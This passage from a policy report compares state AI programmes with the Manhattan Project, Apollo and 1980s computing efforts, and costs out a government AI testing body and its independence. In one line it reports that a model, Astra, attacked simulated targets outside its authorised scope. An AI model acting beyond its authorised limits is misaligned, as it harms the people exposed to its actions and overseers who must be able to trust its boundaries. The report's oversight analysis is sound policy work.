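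6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Switzerland's flagship public model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold, so it is smaller than the models that European officials worry about most.

Swissinfo's *Das Schweizer KI-Modell Apertus nach einem Jahr* reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus is clearly behind similar open-weight models on the project's own published benchmarks, especially in programming, mathematics and logic. The project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, is therefore generous in calling the model competitive with the best open models of the same size. Federico Magnolfi, who works for Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that it was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out. This is one practitioner's estimate, and it is hard to check. Artificial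 Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析*, a page on a site that ranks commercial and open models, has no intelligence score for it.

Apertus does better with languages. About 40 per cent of its training data is in languages other than English, and Artificialy often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's four national languages. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a company, according to CSCS (2026). People have downloaded the model over four million times, although a download doesn't show that anyone used it. The head of its user community knows of at least 70 outside projects that run it. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, follows instructions better and can process images and sound, but Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it and still found commercial models more faithful to their sources.

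Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says it isn't meant to compete with companies' frontier models. He justifies the project partly by the risk of losing access to foreign AI, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, which gives the American export controls on Anthropic's models as an example. Apertus would provide some protection, since Ticino could keep using it to translate documents if Washington cut Switzerland off. But it wouldn't give Swiss officials a better idea of what the blocked models could do, which is what an overseer needs to know.

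The next version of Apertus is already training on thousands of chips and should come out in 2027. Schlag says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own machine, Alps, so the size of that machine now limits the project. Other scientists also want time on Alps, and Apertus's large share of it is controversial.

### Four earlier state programmes

People who want a state frontier programme often compare it with the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Two less famous programmes from the 1980s are also useful comparisons because they tried to build intelligent machines.

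| Programme | Aim | Total cost at the time | Yearly share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, US, 1942–46 | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | $1.9 billion to the end of 1945 | 0.4 per cent at its peak |
| Apollo, US, 1961–72 | People on the Moon by the end of the 1960s | About $25 billion | 0.4 per cent at its peak |
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | Computers that reason and converse | About ¥54 billion ($400 million) | About 0.002 per cent on average |
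| Strategic Computing Initiative, US, 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for the armed forces | About $1 billion | About 0.002 per cent on average |

The US Army managed the Manhattan Project, but companies and universities did most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944 and produced two kinds of bomb in about three years, but a good deal of money and work was wasted. Most of a uranium plant that had cost nearly $480 million was out of use by the end of 1946, and Los Alamos had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb.

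In 1965, NASA had about 34,000 employees, and its contractors had about 377,000 people on NASA work, roughly eleven for every NASA employee. The agency landed people on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, but then had little use for much of what it had built. It cancelled three further landings, and leftover Moon rockets became museum exhibits.

Japan's trade ministry set up a research institute for the Fifth Generation project and staffed it largely with researchers on loan from electronics companies. The project produced working computers, built by the same companies, that split logical reasoning among many processors. But ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialized ones, and in 1992 the ministry gave the software away. The most valuable result was probably the researchers the project had trained.

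DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative through a few programme managers, who paid companies and universities to do the research. They wanted a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-planning system for the navy. The vehicle could follow a road slowly by the time DARPA gave up on it in the late 1980s. DARPA never got the general machine intelligence it had hoped for, but the money helped to develop parallel computers, and university research on driverless vehicles continued.

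Money was only part of the difference between the two pairs. By 1942 physicists understood why a bomb should work, and by 1961 engineers had put people into space. Nobody in 1982 knew how to make a machine reason. A state that trained a frontier model today would be closer to Apollo's position, because companies have shown that the basic method works. But nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a state with that goal would be closer to Japan's position.

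### When two routes beat one

The leaders of the Manhattan Project deliberately paid for several solutions to the same problem. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale, and the project's leaders feared that Germany was ahead. They dropped centrifuges that autumn, but built three other kinds of uranium plant as well as the plutonium reactors.

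Both materials were ready by the summer of 1945, uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. In hindsight one might have been enough, but the leaders could not have known in 1942 which to choose. They sometimes guessed badly. They abandoned the centrifuge, which later became the world's standard way to enrich uranium.

A small example shows when this kind of duplication pays. Suppose success is worth $10 billion, each route costs $1 billion, and each has the same chance p of working, independently of the other. Then the expected gains, in billions of dollars, are:

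one route: 10p − 1

two routes: 10 × (1 − (1 − p)²) − 2

| Chance that each route works | One route | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | $8.0 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 50 per cent | $4.0 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 10 per cent | $0 | −$0.1 billion |

The extra route only helps if it works and the other one fails, which has a probability of p × (1 − p). It is worth paying for when that probability multiplied by the value of success exceeds its cost. Duplication therefore makes sense when the government is very unsure whether a route will work. A second route is unlikely to help if the first will almost certainly work or if both will almost certainly fail.

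The government could also try one route and start the other only if the first failed. This gives the same chance of eventual success and saves $1 billion whenever the first route works. If each route has a 50 per cent chance of working, pursuing both at once is better only if the delay would cost more than $2 billion. The Manhattan Project's leaders thought that a delay might lose the war, so the choice to pursue both at once was fairly easy.

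The calculation also assumes that the routes fail for different reasons. The leading AI companies already pursue several routes at their own expense, but they use similar methods, chips and data. A state laboratory that copied them would probably fail where they failed. If the state pays for another route, it should choose an approach the companies neglect, such as a different way of keeping a model under control.

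### The spending of 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled that spring. The Manhattan Project spent about $860 million in its most expensive year, or about $16 billion in 2026 prices. Apollo spent about $3 billion in 1966, its peak year, or about $30 billion in 2026 prices.

Those comparisons exaggerate the companies' relative spending, because the American economy is much larger now. Both of these programmes took 0.4 per cent of national output at their peaks, which would be about $130 billion in 2026. The four companies' plans still come to more than five times that. The companies planned to invest the Strategic Computing Initiative's average yearly budget, adjusted for inflation, every three or four hours.

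Only part of the companies' money goes to frontier models, and some of it pays for Amazon's warehouses. Unlike NASA, which had nothing to sell, the companies also expect to earn their money back.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single customer, the US government, and a fixed goal. It was clear when each had succeeded, and spending could then fall. A state that matched the best AI model in 2028, by contrast, would be behind again a few months later. Private industry was also not ahead of the government in either field, so the government could hire the best people without bidding against richer employers. A state programme to build frontier models would start behind several companies that have more money and already employ many of the specialists. In that respect it would resemble the Fifth Generation project, whose specialised machines lost to ordinary commercial ones.

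### The case for a state frontier programme

A few company executives decide how powerful the next models will be and when to release them. Voters can't remove these executives. If a public body trained the models, elected politicians could set its goals and withhold a model they considered too dangerous, without worrying about a share price.

A state that trained frontier models would also learn about them without relying on the companies. Its testers could examine a model every week during training and repeat experiments that a company had only described. To find out whether a model can improve itself, they could ask a colleague for access, while officials at AISI have to ask a developer.

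In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out the largest training runs in a few well-guarded facilities. Belfield thinks such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. He would start with a pilot and increase investment gradually in light of the results, which would limit the loss if the idea turned out to be bad. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give other countries a reason to join.

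Belfield expected that if trends continued, only the richest companies and states could afford frontier training by 2030. Such training could need tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. Ten million chips is about 900 times the number in the main part of Alps. He admits that the case for his proposal is much weaker if bigger training runs stop producing better models, or if new methods make training cheap.

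### The case against

The simplest objection to the state building its own models is cost. Even $130 billion a year, about 1,500 times AISI's budget, might not be enough to catch up. For that money, a government could test every frontier model many times over. A government might also find a failing programme hard to stop. British ministers took nine years to abandon the NHS records programme, which was tiny in comparison.

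A state programme could also make other states race. The Manhattan Project is a worrying precedent because the race was partly imaginary. By about 1942, Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, but the Allies did not have good evidence of this until late 1944. By then the project was close to success, and it continued even after Germany surrendered. A government that believed a rival was close to dangerous AI might make the same mistake, and its rival would see the new programme as a reason to hurry too. An alliance like Belfield's would remove some of these rivalries, but it would probably not reassure China.

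Secrecy weakens the promise of democratic control. Harry Truman served almost three months as vice president without knowing the details of the Manhattan Project, and was fully briefed only after he became president. Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. During the project, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The secrecy was therefore better at keeping information from Americans who might have asked questions than from the foreign government it was meant to exclude. A state AI laboratory would have similar reasons for secrecy, since its models could help with cyberattacks and weapons.

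Power is harder to limit when the state owns the model. A company that misuses a powerful model can face prosecutors, regulators and competitors, but a government that used one to watch its opponents would control the prosecutors and regulators. If it had merged the private projects into its own, it would also have no competitors. Belfield's partnership would spread control among several countries, but each would also have to protect the others' secrets.

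A state that builds frontier models also has to oversee itself. The United States tried this with nuclear power. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear technology, and from 1954 it also regulated private reactors. Critics complained for years that it neglected safety to help the industry grow. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave its regulatory role to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

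These objections outweigh the case for a state frontier programme as long as its main purpose is oversight, because an overseer can learn most of what it needs from the cheaper levels and from legal access to the companies' models. A government that fears losing a foreign supplier can keep many public services running with a model like Apertus, at a tiny fraction of the price. If several governments decide to build at the frontier, they should keep the testers in a separate institution with its own budget and, before the first training run begins, give them the power to stop a run.

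## Setting the budget and checking that the capability works

A government that tests frontier models but doesn't build them needs tens of millions of dollars a year, not hundreds of billions. The exact amount depends mainly on how thoroughly its staff test each model.

### A budget for 100 technical staff

This budget is for an American body with 100 technical staff, about as many as AISI has. The compute prices come from Epoch AI's tests and 2025 rental rates. The other figures are rough guesses. Where there are two figures, the first is the low case and the second is the high case.

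- **Pay.** The specialists earn $170,000 or $250,000 on average. Pensions, insurance and payroll taxes add 40 per cent.
- **Compute.** Staff run ten campaigns on each of 15 closed models, at $20,400 or $220,000 per campaign. They also rent chips at $3 an hour for 100 tests of open-weight models and, in the high case, for a million chip-hours of research.
- **Secure premises.** Offices cost $16,000 or $24,000 per employee. Secure rooms cost $5 million or $25 million, spread over ten years. Guards and computer security cost $500,000 or $2 million a year. The high case adds an isolated cluster of 256 chips, which costs $12.8 million and lasts four years.
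- **Outside contracts.** The body signs ten contracts averaging $400,000, or 20 averaging $750,000.
- **Administration.** There are 25 support staff at $120,000 or 50 at $140,000, plus the same 40 per cent. Travel, vetting, recruitment and legal advice cost $1 million or $3 million.

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $23.8 million | $35.0 million |
| Compute | $4.7 million | $37.6 million |
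| Secure premises | $3.0 million | $11.3 million |
| Outside contracts | $4.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Administration | $5.2 million | $12.8 million |
| **Total** | **$40.7 million** | **$111.7 million** |

Compute accounts for almost half of the difference between the totals, and staff pay accounts for less than a sixth. Managers can therefore change the budget more by deciding how many attempts to make at each task than by negotiating salaries.

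Official figures suggest that the low case is too low. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56 million for AI work in 2026 and 82 full-time-equivalent staff, or about $683,000 each. It also requests $16.1 million for 25 more, or $642,000 each. At those rates, 100 specialists and 25 support staff would cost $80 million to $85 million a year. AISI's annual budget is about $89 million. NIST (2024) earlier requested $47.7 million for 44 AI posts, a higher rate per post, perhaps because a new programme has to buy more equipment. At that rate, the same 125 staff would cost $136 million. A government that wants 100 technical staff should probably plan for $80 million to $90 million a year.

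### What Congress debated

CAISI received at most $10 million for 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. A group of representatives asked for more in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Members of the U.S. House, 2026). The Trump administration also requested an increase, from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, although it wanted to cut NIST's total budget by more than half (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

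In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill would only permit the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

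Dividing each sum by the cost per specialist in the worked budget gives a rough idea of what it would buy.

| Yearly funding | Specialists, low case | Specialists, high case |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million, received for 2026 | 25 | 9 |
| $20 million, the bill's limit | 49 | 18 |
| $28 million, the administration's request | 69 | 25 |
| $100 million, Obernolte's figure | 246 | 90 |

The table makes the small budgets look more adequate than they are, because a body with 25 testers has to deal with as many new models as one with 100. In the high case, compute alone would cost nearly twice the bill's $20 million.

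Obernolte's $100 million a year is therefore reasonable for a body of AISI's size. His draft Great American AI Act would provide the same annual amount, $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but it would also require the center to license private auditors. If licensing took a quarter of the money, $75 million a year would be left for testing, slightly less than 100 specialists would need, judging by the official figures.

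Paying the high case's average salary of $250,000 would require a change in the law as well as money. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of Obernolte's bill, lets the center pay salaries up to the vice president's, about $290,000, but only to 15 people.

### Waste and the price of readiness

Testers who have no model to test may look like a waste of money. But a team that is always busy can't start an urgent test. Suppose that one team tests models in the order they arrive, and that both the arrivals and the length of the tests vary at random. Queueing theory then gives:

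average wait = average test length × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the share of time the team is busy. If a test takes two weeks on average, a model waits two weeks when the team is busy half the time, eight weeks at 80 per cent and 18 weeks at 90 per cent. The June executive order gives the American government at most 30 days with a new model, so a team that is busy 80 per cent of the time would often miss the chance to test it. Waits would be shorter if several teams shared one queue.

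In the low case, keeping half of a ten-person team's time free costs about $1.2 million a year. The real cost is lower, because the team can build new tests or rerun a contractor's tests until a model arrives. That is a fair price for readiness, but money is wasted when specialists can't do any useful work because they are waiting for clearance, chips or access. If all 100 specialists were idle for a month, the waste would be $2 million.

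Duplicated tests can be useful or wasteful too. For example, the classified benchmark that the June order requires measures hacking skills that CAISI's staff already tested. If the two groups of testers use different methods and compare results, each can find the other's mistakes. If secrecy prevents them from comparing, the government pays twice and learns little more. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asks the White House to let CAISI work with the National Security Agency, one of the agencies responsible for the benchmark (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

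### Sharing the work between countries

Ten countries that each build the same hacking test waste most of their effort, because software costs almost nothing to copy. In July 2026, AISI and CAISSI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter from Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, to the commerce secretary (Khanna, 2026). Open-weight models are a good place to start joint testing, since no developer can object to allies sharing the results.

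Obernolte's bill would let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries the US treats as adversaries. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that would also set up a coalition with allies to cooperate on standards.

Sharing has limits. If ten institutes use the same faulty test, all ten will be wrong, so each should rerun a sample of the others' work. Governments often can't share tests that use secret knowledge with other countries. An ally can also withhold help, as Britain learned in September. A small country could reasonably rely on others for most routine scores, but it still needs a few people who can tell whether those scores are right and what they mean for its hospitals and power stations.

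### Five checks an outsider can apply

A large budget doesn't prove that a testing body works. A legislator or journalist can ask these questions without technical training:

1. Can the body reproduce a company's claim? Ask for a recent claim that its own staff checked, and how many attempts they made.
2. Can it find faults that the company missed? Look for faults credited to it in the safety reports that companies publish with their models.
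3. Can it answer a minister within days? Choose a past incident and compare the date of the question with the date of the answer.
4. Does it publish unwelcome results? Compare the list of tests it has finished with the list it has published.
5. Has a finding changed a decision? Ask for one decision that would have gone differently, and for a document written at the time that supports this.

A body that passes the first three checks but fails the others has good staff, but nobody listens to them. The opposite is more dangerous, because ministers would be acting on advice from people who can't do the work.

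| Check | CAISSI in 2026 | AISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces claims | Little public evidence on American models | Yes; its findings complicated OpenAI's account of Astra |
| Finds missed faults | None credited in the main summer releases | Yes, dozens |
| Answers in days | Probably | Yes |
| Publishes unwelcome results | Rarely since June | Yes about companies; unclear about its own government |
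| Changes decisions | Little sign of it | Some safeguards and official advice, but no known release |

### CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that observers attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the center's acting director. The center still had no permanent head in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

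In May the Commerce Department removed the details of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June officials told the center to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the president's executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out a month later. But Khanna cites reports that the center had dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models. The administration's own AI plan had called for the center to study these problems and publish the results as appropriate.

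The center also played only a marginal part in the year's biggest decisions about American models. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the center's testers had apparently examined the model days earlier, and Fall met the company and officials to discuss technical questions. So the center could probably work fast enough. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest between people the president listens to, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office asked the administration to explain its process and standards for limiting access to models. Without published standards, outsiders can't tell which test results would change such a decision.

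In October, CNA reports, a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that by November the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry.

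The move has a good defence. The White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI. The Mythos episode supports this, since a body can't prevent much harm if nobody consults it. Others told the Associated Press that being close to Trump might bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, but in November its yearly allocation was still $10 million.

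Obernolte's bill offers a better way to get the same influence. It would give the director a place in every White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director could then advise officials without taking orders from them. An informal reporting line is worse because outsiders can't see what the White House asked the testers to do, or whether they refused.

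### AISI in 2026

AISI is close to senior decision-makers too. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was AISI's chief technology officer. This helps explain why its findings reach the National Cyber Security Centre and the prime minister quickly. AISI also publishes results that companies dislike, including that Astra attacked simulated targets outside its authorised scope.

AISI's independence from ministers is harder to judge. The letter the government published in November warned about risks that Andy Burnham also wanted to talk about, so publishing it did him no harm. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious fault in an AI system that ministers had just bought. There is no public example of AISI publishing such a finding, and no sign that ministers have blocked one.

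AISI's main weakness is that it depends on companies to share their models and has no legal power to make them do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take this access for granted. Relying on the companies' goodwill may also lead testers to soften their reports. AISI's criticism of OpenAI is evidence that this hasn't silenced it, but outsiders can't know whether its staff left out other criticisms.

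### Capture and political control

An overseer can lose its independence to the industry or to politicians. Capture by industry usually happens slowly and without anyone giving an order. Political control, where ministers decide what testers may find or say, can happen in a day. CAISSI's troubles in 2026 look mostly like political control, though some may also have suited the industry.

CAISI also risks capture, because promoting American AI is part of its job. A NIST presentation (2026) lists supporting the adoption of US AI and protecting it from adversaries among CAISI's areas of focus. A tester who finds a serious fault in a popular American model has to report it, which makes the model harder to sell. Congress similarly gave the Atomic Energy Commission the duties of promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and eventually had to separate them.

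A protection against one of these failures can make the other more likely. The White House might have defended removing Burns as a guard against capture, since he came from a company whose models he would have tested. A rule covering every former employee of an AI company would have been a fair way to guard against that. Removing one director four days after he started showed his successors that they could lose the job at any time. Conversely, an agency that no minister can influence may have only the companies to talk to, and may come to share their views.

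| Protection | Helps most against | What Obernolte's bill provides |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Political control | Yes, but it lapses after five years |
| Fixed term for the director | Political control | No |
| Duty to publish | Both | No; the director may publish |
| Outside audit | Both | No; only a yearly report to Congress |

A law makes it harder for a new government to abolish or redirect a testing body. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte calls it "unhealthy" for every administration to start a new agency. But a law can also make capture worse. His bill would forbid the government to regulate a company's related activities using information the company gives CAISI. This would encourage companies to be open with testers, but a regulator that learned of a serious danger this way might be unable to act on it.

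A fixed term would have helped Burns only if the law had also limited the reasons for dismissing him. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. Courts might allow more protection for the director of a body with no power to regulate. Even if they didn't, Congress could require the government to give written reasons for a dismissal. Britain could write a fixed term into law more easily.

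A duty to publish would give more protection. The law could require the body to publish a summary of its tests within 90 days of a model's release, including the tests the model did badly on. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, but would have to explain their reasons to a legislative committee. Budd argues that published findings help researchers and warn businesses about unsafe models. They also let outsiders see whether findings become more lenient after an election or a large donation from a company. A foreign partner also gives some protection, because it can publish joint results itself.

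For the audit, scientists from outside both government and the companies could rerun a random sample of the body's tests every year. The legislature's audit office could hire them and check whether anyone had changed a report after the testers finished it. Audits should also cover people who work at the agency for only a year or two. The Senate bill would require this for temporary fellows, some of whom might otherwise soften a finding about a future employer.

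### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment had most of these protections but still closed. Congress created it by law in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it and appointed its director to a six-year term. Outside experts reviewed its studies, and it published more than 700 reports. In its last full year it cost about $22 million, or roughly $47 million in 2026 prices, nearly five times what CAISSI receives.

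Critics had reasonable complaints. Many reports took more than a year, so some arrived after Congress had voted, and other congressional bodies did similar work. Some Republicans also resented a 1984 study that cast doubt on President Reagan's plans for missile defence. After Republicans won control of both houses, they ended the office's funding, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office. Congress's audit office did not set up a large team for similar work until 2019.

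The saving was tiny beside the federal budget, but the new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and few members fought for an office whose reports they rarely needed urgently. A testing body that answers urgent questions within days would have more defenders. Funding it for several years at a time, as AISI is funded, would also protect it better than a yearly sum that Congress can cut to nothing. A levy on AI developers would give it a steadier income, but could make it reluctant to do anything that shrank the industry. Legislators could limit that risk by setting the body's budget themselves and adjusting the levy each year to raise that amount.
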